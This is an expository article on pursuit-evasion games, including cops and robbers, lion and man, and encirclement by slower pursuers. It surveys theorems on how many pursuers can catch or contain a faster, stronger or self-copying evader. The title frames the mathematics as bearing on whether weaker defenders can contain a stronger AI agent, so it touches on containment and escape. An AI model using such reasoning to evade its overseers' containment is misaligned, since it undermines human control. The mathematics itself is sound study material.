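# When weaker defenders can contain a stronger agent: pursuit games and what they imply for AI

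## What it means for a weaker side to contain a stronger one

Pursuit–evasion games are mathematical models of chase and search. The pursuers try to catch an evader or shut it in, and the evader tries to stay free. In many versions the evader is stronger because it runs faster, sees more, or can destroy a pursuer that comes too close. The weaker side can sometimes still be sure of winning, but the number of pursuers alone does not determine when. A theorem in *Cop and robber games when the robber can hide and ride* (Chalopin, Chepoi and colleagues, 2010) implies that on any network without loops, one pursuer who moves a single step per turn can always catch an evader who can run any distance per turn, provided the evader cannot run past the pursuer. *Escaping an Infinitude of Lions* (Abrahamsen, Holm and colleagues, 2020) shows that on an open plane, a man who runs only slightly faster than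 the lions chasing him can escape infinitely many of them.

### Where the games come from

The oldest of the puzzles that matter here is the lion and man, which Richard Rado invented in the late 1930s and the mathematician J. E. Littlewood helped to make famous. A lion and a man, both treated as points, run at the same top speed in a closed circular arena. For years the accepted answer was that the lion wins by staying on the line from the centre to the man and closing in along it. In 1952 Abram Besicovitch found an escape, which Bollobás, Leader and Walters (2009), in *Lion and Man*, retell. The man runs in short straight stretches. Each stretch is at right angles to the line from the centre to where he stands, and he picks the direction that leads away from the lion. If stretch number i has length t_i, Pythagoras's theorem gives his new distance from the centre:

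r_{i+1}² = r_i² + t_i²

The stretches are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their lengths add up to infinity, so he can run for ever. The squares of the lengths have a finite sum, so he never reaches the wall if the first stretch is short enough.

Rufus Isaacs applied calculus to such problems at the RAND Corporation, with missile guidance as an early application, and published *Differential Games* in 1965. In 1976, Torrence Parsons studied pursuit on a network, with searchers hunting an evader they cannot see. Most of the network theorems concern the cop game, which Alain Quilliot introduced in his 1978 thesis in Paris and Richard Nowakowski and Peter Winkler introduced independently in a paper published in 1983. Their game had a single cop, and Aigner and Fromme extended it to several in 1984.

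### Turns, capture and winning strategies

A graph is a set of places (nodes) joined by direct links (edges). In the standard cop game, the cops choose their starting nodes, and then the robber, who can see them, chooses his. The two sides then take turns. On the cops' turn, each cop moves along one edge or stays put, and the robber does the same on his turn. The cops win if one of them is ever on the robber's node, and the robber wins if he can avoid this forever. "Cop" and "robber" are this game's names for pursuer and evader, like "lion" and "man" in Rado's game.

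Capture means that a pursuer reaches the evader's position, or comes within a set distance of it, called the capture radius. Confinement is a weaker condition, in which the pursuers permanently keep the evader within a limited region, whether or not they ever catch it. Proofs of capture often establish confinement first. *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (Abrahamsen, Holm et al., 2017) does this to prove that three lions can catch an equally fast man in a bounded region with lakes in it. Two lions guard a path on either side of the man, each moving so that it will catch him as soon as he steps on its path. The third lion then starts guarding a new path between them. This confines the man to a narrower strip and frees one of the first two lions to guard the next path. The lions repeat this until the man's strip contains no lake, then use a different strategy to catch him.

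A strategy is a rule that takes the moves so far and gives the next one. A winning strategy succeeds whatever the other side does. In the cop game on a finite graph, exactly one side has a winning strategy. When motion is continuous, both sides can have one, as the lion and the man do in arenas built by Bollobás, Leader and Walters. These strategies don't contradict each other, because two rules that each react instantly to the other need not produce any actual run of play. Against any finite number of lions, only the faster man has a winning strategy. Against infinitely many, he still has one, but Abrahamsen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the lions have one too.

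Whether the players take turns or move continuously can change who wins. In Rado's arena, the man escapes if both move continuously, but the lion catches him if they take turns. The number of turns this takes grows no faster than the square of the arena's radius.

### A line, a ring and the cop number

On a line of five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, a cop starts on node 1 and the robber does best to start on node 5. The cop walks towards him and, because he can't get around her, catches him on her fourth step. A longer line takes more steps, but one cop is still enough. The same strategy works on any tree, which is a connected graph without loops, because each step towards the robber shuts him out of the branches behind the cop until he runs out of room. Even a slow cop can catch a fast robber this way, as long as he can't pass through the node where she stands.

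On a ring of four nodes, suppose the cop stands on node 1 and the robber on node 3, opposite her. If she steps to node 2, he steps to node 4, and if she waits, he waits too. He ends each turn two steps away from her, and she can move only one step at a time, so she never catches him. Keeping two steps away also works on every longer ring.

On the ring of four nodes, two cops start on nodes 1 and 3 and catch the robber on their first move, whichever other node he picks. On a longer ring, one cop stands still, which turns the rest of the ring into a line, and the other walks along it until he catches the robber.

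The cop number of a graph is the smallest number of cops that can always catch an equally fast, visible robber on it. Every graph has a cop number, because a cop on every node is sure to win. Any line has cop number 1, and any ring of four or more nodes has cop number 2, no matter how long it is.

### A guarantee and a good chance

One cop "loses" on the ring of four only in the sense that some robber can avoid her for ever. She may still catch most robbers. Komarov and Winkler (2013), in *Catching the Drunk Robber on a Graph*, studied a "drunk" robber, who moves to a random neighbouring node each turn. A single cop catches him with probability one on any connected graph, unless she is trying to lose. If she plays well, the average capture time is at most the number of nodes, plus a term that becomes negligible by comparison on large graphs.

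The ring of four shows the contrast. Suppose the cop and the drunk start at opposite corners and both must move every turn. She steps next to him, and he then moves at random, with a one-half chance of walking into her. If he goes the other way, they are at opposite corners again, so the chase lasts two moves on average. If she is allowed to wait, she can stay put for a turn while he moves to a node next to her, then catch him for certain on her second move. A robber moving at the same speed on the same ring can stay free forever by keeping to the corner opposite the cop.

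So defenders can catch typical evaders quickly on average and still have no guarantee of catching every evader. The average is a fair guide when the evader wanders, but if the evader may look for the one line of play that escapes, the defenders need a guarantee.

### Ways of being more capable

An evader can outclass its pursuers in several ways, and the number of extra pursuers needed to compensate varies enormously. Speed is the most familiar advantage. The speed ratio is the pursuers' speed divided by the evader's. When it is above 1, a single cop who sees the robber wins on any connected graph, because she can shorten the distance at every move. When it is below 1, the outcome depends on the graph. One cop can catch even a robber of unlimited speed on a tree, but on other graphs a modest gain in the robber's speed greatly increases the number of cops needed. *Variations on Cops and Robbers*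 (Frieze, Krivelevich and Loh, 2010) gives a graph with n nodes on which two cops are enough at equal speed, but on the order of √n are needed once the robber can take two steps per turn.

Speed is different from reach, the ability to get past things that would stop a merely fast runner. *Cops and Robber Game with a Fast Robber* (Mehrabian, 2010) studies a robber who may follow a path of any length in one turn but may not pass through a node where a cop stands. On a line of 30 nodes, one cop can catch him by walking from end to end. If he could also jump over cops, with no change in speed, he could land each turn on any node that no cop can reach in one step. The cops would then win only by standing so that every node has a cop on it or next to it, which takes ten cops on this line.

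Strength, meaning the power to destroy pursuers, is easier to counter, at least on a graph. *The robber strikes back* (Bonato, Finbow and colleagues, 2013) introduced a game in which the robber can remove a lone cop by moving onto her node. On a line of four or more nodes, one cop no longer wins, since the robber attacks as soon as she steps next to him. Two cops who travel together do win, because if he removes one, the other captures him. The same pairing works on every graph, so this kind of strength at most doubles the number of cops needed. On rings of four to six nodes, two cops are still enough, and on rings of seven or more, the number needed rises from two to three.

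In *k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas*, Bopardikar and Suri (2011) study a similar contest in continuous space, where the players have the same top speed and move in discrete steps. To capture the lion, k hyenas must reach it at the same moment, and the lion kills any smaller group that reaches it. In a bounded convex region (one without dents or holes), the hyenas can always capture the lion. In unbounded space, they can do so only if the lion is suitably surrounded at some point.

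Pursuers with limited sight may have to find the evader before they can chase it. Clarke and colleagues (2017), in *Limited Visibility Cops and Robbers*, studied cops who see only a few steps ahead or nothing at all, and showed that there is no upper limit on how many extra cops this can require. Cops who can find the robber may still be unable to catch him. *Patrolling cop vs omniscient robber* (Chiarelli, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026) again uses the ring of four as an example. A lone cop who sees one step ahead is sure to spot the robber there, because her first step brings her next to him. He then steps to the opposite corner, and capture still takes two cops. On any finite network whose edges have lengths, however, one cop who never sees the robber is still sure to run into him if she is fast enough relative to him, according to *A cop-robber game on metric graphs* (2025).

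Catching an evader that copies itself is closely related to catching one that nobody can see. Chiarelli and colleagues describe the hunt for an unseen robber as a cleaning task, in which a node is dirty if the robber might be there. Every node starts dirty. Each round, the cop cleans the nodes within her capture radius, and dirt spreads from the remaining dirty nodes to neighbours she is not covering. The rules are the same if each dirty node instead holds a copy of the evader, and every copy puts new copies on the neighbouring nodes each turn. Seeing the copies doesn't help the cop, because she can work out in advance where they will be.

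On a seven-node tree with a central node and three arms of two nodes each, one cop can catch an ordinary visible robber but can't contain an evader that spreads by copying itself. She can clear the first arm, but clearing the second keeps her away from the centre long enough for copies from the third to pass through it and refill the first. Adding a second cop who stays at the centre solves the problem, as does giving the lone cop a capture radius of one.

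Skill, the ability to find good moves, differs from all of these because it is not written into the rules. Most of the theorems assume that both sides play perfectly, so they don't fully settle what happens when one side is the better player. If the pursuers have a winning strategy, it works against even the most skilful evader, because it covers every sequence of moves the evader could make. Less skilful pursuers only have to find that strategy and follow it without error. However, *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete* (Kinnersley, 2013) proves that finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. If the evader has the winning strategy instead, a perfect evader would escape, but an actual one might play like the drunk on the ring and be caught.

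## Numbers against speed in open space

In open space, pursuers have no corridors to block, so they can counter the evader's speed only with their numbers and positions. A few well-placed pursuers can catch an equally fast evader, but no finite number can catch one that is even slightly faster if capture requires exact contact. Slower pursuers have a chance only if each can capture the evader from some distance away, and even then they have to move in the right way.

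### Equal speeds inside a wall

Besicovitch's man escapes a single lion in a closed disc, but a lion that always runs straight at him gets arbitrarily close without ever reaching him, as Bollobás and colleagues point out. Any capture radius above zero would therefore let the lion win. The man must also stay off the wall. If he runs along it, a lion that starts at the centre and stays on the line from the centre to the man catches him within a quarter of a lap. The lion's path is a semicircle whose diameter is the arena's radius, so it is exactly as long as the man's quarter-lap. The man must also be able to turn sharply, because Croft proved that one lion can catch him if there is a limit on how tightly his path may bend.

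Croft showed that n pursuers, but no fewer, can catch an equally fast evader in an n-dimensional ball. It therefore takes two lions to catch the evader in a disc, and three birds to catch a fly in a spherical cage.

Obstacles can raise the number of lions needed, because they give the man loops to run around. Three lions are always enough in a bounded region with lakes, but two sometimes are not. The counterexample is based on the dodecahedron, a solid with twelve five-sided faces and three edges meeting at every corner. Suppose the man and two lions can run only along its edges. From the corner where he stands, the man can run to three others. Every loop on the solid has at least five edges, so a lion elsewhere can be within one edge's length of only one of those three corners. Two lions therefore leave at least one corner free, and the man can run there and do the same again. Berarducci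 and Intrigila proved this for a network of curves in the plane, and Bhadauria and colleagues widened the curves into corridors. Abrahamsen and colleagues independently found a similar construction and published a complete drawing of a region where the man can evade two lions.

### Surrounding an equally fast evader

In an open plane with no wall, whether lions can catch an equally fast man depends on where they and the man start. Rado and Rado, and separately Janković, proved that the lions can catch him if and only if he starts strictly inside their convex hull, the region that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose.

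One half of the proof shows that the man escapes if he starts outside the hull or on its edge. In that case, some straight line through him has no lions on one side. He runs into that side at right angles to the line, and no lion ever catches him.

For the other half, the lions need a rule for closing in. Casini and Garulli (2022) analysed an older one in *On the advantage of centralized strategies in the three-pursuer single-evader game*. Each lion has a line halfway between it and the man, at right angles to the line joining them. The man can reach any point on his side of this line before that lion does. With three lions around him, the lines form a triangle with the man inside. When he moves towards a lion's line, that lion mirrors his move, so the line stays where it is and the two will meet if he reaches it. When he moves away from the line, the lion copies his move exactly, and the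 line slides along behind him. Whichever way he runs, he moves away from at least one side, so the triangle shrinks, keeping its shape, until he has no room left.

Suppose three lions are evenly spaced around a man, each 10 units away, and all four run at one unit of distance per unit of time. The lions form a triangle with sides about 17.3 units long, and by Casini and Garulli's formula 17.3 is also the longest time the man can survive. Each lion can ignore the others and needs to know only its own position and the man's position and direction. Perfect coordination would not bring the time below 15 in this example, and Casini and Garulli proved that coordination can at best halve the time from any starting positions.

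The choice of rule matters much more than the coordination. Suppose the same three lions all run straight at the man, and he runs straight through the middle of the gap between two of them. If d is a lion's distance from him and ψ is the angle between his direction and the direction in which he sees the lion, then d × (1 − cos ψ) stays constant throughout the chase. For the two lions beside the gap, it starts at 10 × (1 − ½) = 5. They swing round until they are directly behind him, where ψ is 180 degrees and d is 2.5. They then follow him at that distance for ever, so he escapes even though he was surrounded at the start.

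Two pursuers can't surround an evader, since their convex hull is only the line segment between them. Casini and Garulli (2022) also solved the two-pursuer game and found that two equally fast pursuers can capture the evader only with a capture radius above zero, and only from some starting positions. Casini and Garulli (2024) had larger groups manoeuvre until the chase reduced to the two-pursuer game, then use the solution to that game. This method isn't always the quickest, but it consistently shortened the chase.

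An evader that can destroy small groups is harder to surround. Bopardikar and Suri studied a game in which a lion evades hyenas, and k hyenas must reach it together to capture it. They proved that a smaller region, called the k-hull, replaces the convex hull in this game. A point is in the k-hull if every straight line through it has at least k hyenas on each side, counting any on the line. The hyenas win in the open plane exactly when the lion is at some moment in the interior of this region. If it never is, the lion can find a line through its position with fewer than k hyenas on one side, and it runs toward that side at right angles to the line. There are too few hyenas ahead to stop it, and those behind can't catch up.

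If the lion is inside the k-hull, the hyenas move so that each stays in the same compass direction from the lion. This keeps the lion inside the k-hull. Whichever way it runs, at least k hyenas are ahead of it and can use its move to close in.

The definition determines how many hyenas this takes. If the lion is in the interior of the k-hull, a line through the lion and any one hyena must have at least k other hyenas strictly on each side, which makes at least 2k + 1 in all. An evenly spaced ring of that size is enough. So it takes three hyenas to surround an ordinary evader, five to surround one that can kill a lone attacker, and seven to surround one that can kill a pair. The number needed grows linearly with the evader's strength, which is a mild increase compared with what its speed requires.

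### A slightly faster evader

An evader that runs at speed σ, slightly above 1, can escape any finite number of pursuers that run at speed 1, even if they surround it at the start. Chernous'ko (1976) proved this in *A problem of evasion from many pursuers*, and showed that the evader can escape while staying near a straight path chosen in advance.

*Evasion Differential Game of One Evader and Many Slow Pursuers* (Ibragimov, 2023) gives a newer strategy based on a sidestep. The evader runs straight ahead until some pursuer comes within a chosen distance a. At each moment of the sidestep, if the pursuer is moving sideways at speed s, the evader moves sideways at s + α, where α is a small extra amount, always away from the pursuer's side. It uses the rest of its speed to go forward. With σ = 1.2 and α = 0.05, the evader gains at least 0.19 units of forward distance per unit of time, however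 the pursuer divides its speed between sideways and forward motion. The sidestep lasts for 20a units of time. By the end, the evader is more than 2a ahead, and a slower pursuer directly behind it is no longer a threat. The two are never closer than a/45 during the manoeuvre.

A second pursuer may arrive while the evader is still getting round the first. The evader then waits until the second is much closer before sidestepping it, so that the new sidestep is too small to spoil the old one. In Ibragimov's proof, the distance at which each sidestep begins is a fixed fraction of the previous distance, 1/9,216 for σ = 1.2 and α = 0.05. If the first sidestep begins when a pursuer is a kilometre away, the second begins at 11 centimetres and the third at about a hundredth of a millimetre. Ibragimov chose these constants to make the proof work, and a real evader could probably manage with larger distances.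 Still, distances this small show how much the theorem depends on treating the players as points. A group of m pursuers can force at most m(m + 1)/2 close approaches, or 55 for ten pursuers.

Abrahamsen and colleagues, who learned of Chernous'ko's result only later, proved the same thing by adding the lions one at a time. Suppose the man has a plan that keeps him a safe distance from the first n lions without using his full speed. To deal with one more lion, he marks closely spaced milestones along his planned route and runs from each to the next. If the new lion is in his way, he makes a small detour around it and uses some of his spare speed to get back on schedule. The detour can't bring him into contact with the first n lions as long as it is small compared with his safe distance from them.

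Evading each lion uses up some of the man's spare speed, but he can divide that speed into infinitely many shares. Spare speed of 0.2, for example, can be split into 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. Abrahamsen and colleagues use this to extend the result to countably many lions, meaning infinitely many that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In their example, the man starts at (√2, 0) and there is a lion at every point of the plane whose coordinates are both fractions. Some lions start within any distance of him, however small, but none ever touches him.

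Kuchkarov and Ibragimov showed in *An Analogue of the π-strategy in Pursuit and Evasion Differential Games* that a faster evader can also avoid many pursuers on curved surfaces. In *Evasion differential game of a faster evader from multiple pursuers* (2026), Ibragimov and Tursunaliev added a force that pulls every player towards a fixed point and grows with distance from that point. The evader still escapes from any starting positions, with the same limit on the number of close approaches.

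Adding slower pursuers to a team may not help it catch the evader. Petrov and Shchelchkov (2012), in *To the problem of Chernous'ko*, studied teams in which some pursuers are as fast as the evader and others are slower. The evader must stay inside a convex region with flat sides. They found conditions under which the slower pursuers have no effect on whether the evader can escape.

### Why a wall alone does not help

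The faster evader doesn't need unlimited room to escape. Ibragimov's evader can stay within any distance it chooses of a straight line through its starting point, and its strategy works from any positions in which no pursuer is already touching it. Inside a walled arena, the evader can therefore run laps of a square that stays clear of the wall, restarting the strategy at each corner with smaller trigger distances. Pursuers it has left behind can cut across the square and meet it again, so the number of approaches is no longer limited, but the evader escapes every time.

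The outcome therefore changes abruptly once the man is faster than the lions. In a walled disc, two lions catch a man who is exactly as fast as they are, but a million can't be sure of catching one who is a tenth of a per cent faster.

Walls become useful to the pursuers once they have a capture radius. Suppose 25 pursuers, who can each catch anything within 2 metres, line up at intervals of 4 metres across a walled square field 100 metres on each side and walk from one end to the other. Every point on their line is within 2 metres of a pursuer, so an evader can't cross it at any speed, and the far wall stops it from retreating. The evader could escape through the gaps if the capture radius were zero, or round the end of the line if there were no walls.

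Pursuers can make some use of a wall that the evader can cross, but a single pursuer patrolling it is weak. *Escape from an Orbiting Pursuer with a Nonzero Capture Radius* (Mora, Casbeer and colleagues, 2023) puts a fast evader inside a circle and a slower pursuer on the circle. The evader can always escape if it is free to turn, and it risks capture only if it commits to a straight dash. If it dashes from the centre of a circle of radius 1, a pursuer with half its speed and a capture radius of 0.5 can cover every exit within about 58 degrees on either side of the pursuer's starting position, or roughly a third of the circle.

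### What a capture radius changes

How many slower pursuers does it take to surround a faster evader in the open? Garcia and Bopardikar (2021), in *Cooperative Containment of a High-speed Evader*, answered this by working out which escape routes each pursuer blocks. Write γ for the speed ratio, ρ for the capture radius and d for the distance between pursuer and evader. If the evader runs straight to a point S, the pursuer can head for S too, and it makes a capture if it gets within ρ of S in time. The points where it only just succeeds satisfy

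(distance from pursuer to S) = γ × (distance from evader to S) + ρ

and form a closed curve around the pursuer called a Cartesian oval. When ρ is zero the curve is a circle, known as the Apollonius circle. Seen from the evader's position, the oval covers a range of directions centred on the pursuer. The blocked half-angle, measured from the centre of that range to its edge, simplifies to

φ = arcsin γ + arcsin(ρ/d)

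The first term comes from the pursuer's ability to move across and cut the evader off, and it doesn't depend on distance. The second is the half-width of the capture disc as the evader sees it, which is all that a stationary pursuer would block.

At a speed ratio of 0.6 and a capture radius of zero, each pursuer blocks 36.9 degrees on either side, or 73.7 degrees in total. Four pursuers cover only 295 of the 360 degrees, so a closed ring takes five. With a capture radius of 2, a pursuer 20 units away blocks 42.6 degrees on either side. Five are still needed, but their blocked angles now overlap comfortably. At 10 units, each pursuer blocks 48.4 degrees on either side, and four are enough. The ring needs only four pursuers once they are within about 14 units of the evader, and only three within about 5.

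The same formula gives the smallest evenly spaced ring for other speed ratios:

| Speed ratio | Capture radius 0 | Capture radius 2, distance 20 | Capture radius 2, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 16 | 11 |

A capture radius helps the slowest pursuers most. When pursuers move at a tenth of the evader's speed, a radius of 2 reduces the number needed for the ring at close range from 32 to 11. When they move at nine tenths of its speed, the same radius doesn't change the number.

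For pursuers that aren't evenly spaced, Garcia and Bopardikar check each pair of neighbours. The overlap between two neighbours is the sum of their blocked half-angles minus the angle between them as the evader sees it. A negative overlap is a gap, and the evader escapes by running straight through it. In the evenly spaced ring of five at distance 20, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and their blocked half-angles add up to 85.2 degrees, so each overlap is 13.2 degrees. With a capture radius of zero, each overlap would be only 1.7 degrees.

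### Keeping the ring closed

A ring with no gaps blocks every straight escape begun at that moment, if the pursuers react correctly. Gaps can still open as soon as everyone starts moving. Garcia and Bopardikar showed this with five pursuers at a speed ratio of 0.6 and a capture radius of 2. All the overlaps were positive at the start, and each pursuer ran straight at the evader. The evader headed between two of them, where a wide gap soon opened, and escaped.

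The evenly spaced ring at distance 20 shows how this happens. The evader runs through the middle of one gap, with a pursuer 36 degrees to each side. Both pursuers run toward its current position, so they don't stop the angle between them from widening as it approaches. After the evader has run about 4 units, the overlap has gone, though both pursuers are still more than 14 units away. It passes between them at a distance of 4.9, well outside their capture radius. If the pursuers start at distance 10, where even four could have closed the ring, the evader still gets past all five, at a distance of about 2.5.

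If the same two pursuers aim ahead of the evader, at the point where their ovals meet on its route, they catch it after it has run 16.3 units. The only change is that two of the five run in a different direction, with all speeds and reach the same as before.

A real evader will turn when it sees the pursuers coming, so Garcia and Bopardikar give them roles that can change from moment to moment. The two neighbours with the smallest overlap are the active pursuers, and they head for the nearest point where their ovals intersect. The others try to prevent new gaps. Each moves to increase its overlap with the neighbour closer to the active pair, running almost sideways around the ring and only slightly inwards. At a distance of 20 and a capture radius of 2, its path is about 96 degrees from the line that runs outwards from the evader through the pursuer. If the evader turns towards a different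 weak point, a different pair becomes active. The pursuers don't need to communicate, because each can see every position and work out its own role.

In their simulation, five pursuers who followed these rules caught the evader, and the weakest overlap grew throughout the chase. This single run doesn't prove that the weakest overlap always grows, and Garcia and Bopardikar left that proof for future work. They also left open how to handle a second link becoming equally weak during the chase, and how to handle irregular rings, where the evader may be able to get round a pursuer that is much closer than its neighbours.

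The earlier paper *Constraint Conditions of Successful Capture in Multi-Pursuers vs One-Evader Games* (2012) made a much stronger claim. It proposed that n slower pursuers can always capture the evader if the speed ratio is above sin(π/n), the evader starts inside the polygon they form, and neighbouring Apollonius circles touch or overlap. A speed ratio of 0.6 is above the threshold for five pursuers (0.588) but below the threshold for four (0.707). The zero-radius column of the table uses this calculation, which is correct as a test of whether a ring is closed at the start.

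The formula can't be a correct condition for capture if the pursuers have to touch the evader, because Chernous'ko's theorem shows that a faster evader can escape any number of pursuers, even when surrounded. The formula considers only straight escape routes, but the evader can escape by sidestepping. The 2012 paper relied partly on simulations for support, and simulations that move robots in small time steps usually have to count a near miss as a capture. If these simulations did so, the pursuers had a capture radius that the formula leaves out.

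Later papers are also unclear about the capture radius. Chen, Zha and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-player pursuit-evasion games with one superior evader*, gave conditions on the number of pursuers and their starting layout, along with a scheme for shrinking the ring while keeping it closed. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative pursuit with multi-pursuer and one faster free-moving evader*, derived sufficient conditions from the layout and the speed ratios, and tested their method on ground robots. Garcia and Bopardikar object that both papers give the pursuers a capture radius but base the geometry on point capture. In a static count, this can overstate the number of pursuers needed. At a speed ratio of 0.6, a capture radius of 2 and a distance of 10, the count is five using the Apollonius circle, which assumes point capture, and four using the oval, which accounts for the radius.

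### Encirclement with a guarantee

Pursuers can guarantee capture when the evader is no faster than they are. In *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies*, Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that keeps the evader inside the pursuers' convex hull until they catch it, even when they don't know which way it is heading. The evader can leave the hull only by crossing the straight line between two neighbouring pursuers. When it reaches such a line, those two move outwards. If both run directly outwards at full speed, the line moves with them, and an evader that is no faster can't cross it.

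To turn encirclement into capture, Patra and colleagues have the pursuers run straight at the evader whenever it is in the interior of the hull. When it reaches an edge, the two pursuers there move partly outwards and partly towards it. With n pursuers running at speed 1, an evader whose top speed is μ, and a capture radius r, this guarantees capture within a time of

(sum of the starting distances − n × r) / (n × (1 − μ))

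Patra and colleagues simulated three pursuers with a capture radius of 0.3 and an evader speed of 0.7. The formula guarantees capture within 3.1 seconds, and the pursuers took at most 1.25 seconds against each evasion strategy tested. From the same starting positions, the limit rises to 9.3 seconds at an evader speed of 0.9 and 93 seconds at 0.99. At equal speed the formula's denominator is zero and capture is no longer guaranteed, although encirclement still holds. Casini and Garulli's lions catch an equally fast man, but they react to the direction he is running, which Patra and colleagues' pursuers don't know.

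The encirclement part also fails against a faster evader. The line between two slower pursuers can't move outwards as fast as the evader can run, so an evader that reaches the line can always cross it unless a capture disc at one of the line's ends stops it. Patra and colleagues list the case of faster evaders and enough pursuers with capture discs as an open problem.

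## Numbers against speed on a network

In the open plane, no finite number of slower pursuers can be sure of touching a faster evader, but on a finite network enough cops can always catch the robber, because a cop on every node leaves the robber no free node. The minimum number of cops depends on the network, and on some networks it changes sharply once the robber is faster than the cops.

### Guarding a shortest path

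At equal speed, the cops' most useful tool is Aigner and Fromme's result that a single cop can guard a shortest path between two nodes, however long it is. Baird and Bonato (2013), in *Meyniel's conjecture on the cop number*, describe the method as following the robber's shadow. If the nodes of the path are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on from one end, a robber four steps from node 0, anywhere in the graph, has his shadow on node 4. If he is further from node 0 than the path is long, his shadow is on the last node.

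Each step changes the robber's distance from node 0 by at most one, so his shadow stays on the path and moves at most one node per turn. The cop can catch the shadow as she would catch a robber on a line, and then stay with it. Because the path is a shortest one, node 4 is exactly four steps from node 0, so a robber who steps onto the path lands on his own shadow. The cop is then at most one step behind and catches him on her next move.

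Aigner and Fromme used guarded paths as fences to prove that three cops are enough on every planar graph, however many nodes it has. A planar graph is one that can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. The cops close in by guarding one path after another, as the three lions do when they trap a man among lakes.

Some planar graphs need all three cops. For example, two cops can't catch a robber on the network formed by a dodecahedron's corners and edges. By the same argument, the robber always has a safe move on any graph with no loops shorter than five edges, as long as each node has more neighbours than there are cops.

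The fences also work on some graphs that aren't planar. Flower snarks are ring-shaped graphs in which every node has three neighbours, and *The cop number of the flower snarks, and the generalized Petersen graphs* (2026) shows that three cops are enough to catch the robber on them. Two cops act as fences on either side of the robber, and the third lets those two move closer together.

### Meyniel's conjecture

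Other graphs need many more cops. A projective plane is a finite arrangement of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one common line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. Its graph has a node for every point and every line, and an edge joins each point to every line it lies on. Because two points never share two lines, the graph has no loops shorter than six edges. If every line has 32 points, the graph has 1,986 nodes, each with 32 neighbours, and the smallest number of cops that can win is 32. For larger projective planes, the number of cops needed stays close to √(n/2), where n is the number of nodes.

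In 1985 Henri Meyniel conjectured that no graph is much worse than this. More exactly, his conjecture is that for some constant d, at most d√n cops are enough on every connected graph with n nodes. For decades the proven bounds were hardly better than one cop per node. The best of them, from 2011, was

n / 2^((1 − o(1))√(log₂ n))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The number below the line grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

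*A proof of the weak Meyniel Conjecture* (Erde, November 2026) replaced this bound with a constant times n^(3/4) × ln n. Jesse Geneson independently obtained essentially the same bound that month. Meyniel's own conjecture, a bound of a constant times √n, was still open when Erde's proof appeared. When a graph becomes 10,000 times larger, √n grows 100-fold and n^(3/4) grows 1,000-fold, while the 2011 bound grows almost 10,000-fold for large enough graphs.

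Erde, who developed the initial proof strategy with ChatGPT 6.1 Sol, starts by assigning cops to guard paths. As long as the robber's territory contains a shortest path of more than d edges, one more cop guards that path. The guarded paths don't overlap, so this uses at most about n/d cops. When no such path remains, any two nodes in the robber's territory are at most d steps apart.

For that region, Erde first considers a robber who picks his whole route at random from a list the cops know. One cop forecasts where he will be at some later time and gets there before him. As he advances, she moves backwards along his likely route to meet him partway, revising her forecast after each of his moves. The robber's position takes at most log₂ n bits to specify. Erde proves that, with the right timing, the cop learns only about half that much from his moves about the positions she is forecasting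 while she carries out her plan. Her chance of meeting him is then at least about 2^(−½ log₂ n), which is 1/√n.

Enough cops can turn a small chance of intercepting any random robber into a guarantee of intercepting every robber. The first cop follows a plan that intercepts at least 1/√n of all possible routes. The second follows a plan that intercepts at least the same share of the routes the first one misses. Adding cops in this way until no route is left takes about d√n cops, times some logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the total, n/d + d√n, is smallest when d is about n^(1/4), which gives about n^(3/4) cops.

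A bound based on the total number of nodes can overstate how many cops are needed. Suppose an airline network has 100 hubs and 10,000 small airports, each with flights only to hubs. The hubs form a vertex cover, a set of nodes that touches every edge. If the smallest vertex cover has k nodes, k cops can occupy it and catch the robber on their first move, since every other node is next to a cop. Bose, Esperet and colleagues (2026), in *Cops and robber in graphs with bounded vertex cover number*, proved that far fewer cops are enough when k is large. Their bound has the same form as the one from 2011, with k in place of n.

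In part of their proof, the cops work in shifts. Patrols leave a base one after another, and each heads for the nodes near the base that the robber could reach within a fixed number of turns. The cops wait there, then return to base for their next shift. Whenever the robber enters a guarded node, a cop from one of the patrols is already there.

### A robber who moves two steps at a time

Guarding a path fails when the robber is faster than the cop, because the robber's shadow can jump two nodes in a turn and the cop falls behind. In *Variations on Cops and Robbers*, Frieze, Krivelevich and Loh show how many extra cops a faster robber can require. Their graph is like a map on which every pair of towns has its own road, with one stopping place halfway. With 100 towns, it has 5,050 nodes.

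Two cops can catch an equally fast robber on this map. Suppose they start in two towns and the robber waits in a third. When one cop steps onto the road towards him, he has to leave, but he gets only as far as the halfway point of another road. The cops then close in on the two ends of that road, one cop to each end.

At speed 2 the robber never has to stop halfway along a road. A cop can threaten at most two towns at once, by standing on the road between them, so 49 cops always leave at least two towns unthreatened. When a cop moves next to him, the robber runs to one of those towns. The road there is clear, because a cop at its halfway point would be threatening that town.

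Fifty cops are enough to win. They start at the halfway points of 50 roads that have no towns in common, so they threaten every town. The robber has to start on a road, and two cops move into the towns at its ends. Doubling the robber's speed has therefore multiplied the number of cops needed by 25, and with 1,000 towns it would multiply it by 250.

Higher speeds can require still more cops. Frieze and colleagues proved that for any finite robber speed R above 2, some graphs with n vertices need at least n^(1 − 1/(R − 2)) cops. Alon and Mehrabian, in *On a Generalization of Meyniel's Conjecture on the Cops and Robbers Game*, raised this lower bound to a constant times n^(R/(R + 1)).

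| Robber's speed | Cops that some graphs need, up to a constant | Growth of that number when n grows a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| 2 | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | n^(3/4) | about 31,600 |
| 5 | n^(5/6) | 100,000 |
| Unlimited | n | 1,000,000 |

Mehrabian conjectured that, for every finite speed, no graph needs more cops than these powers give, up to a constant factor. At speed 1 this is Meyniel's conjecture.

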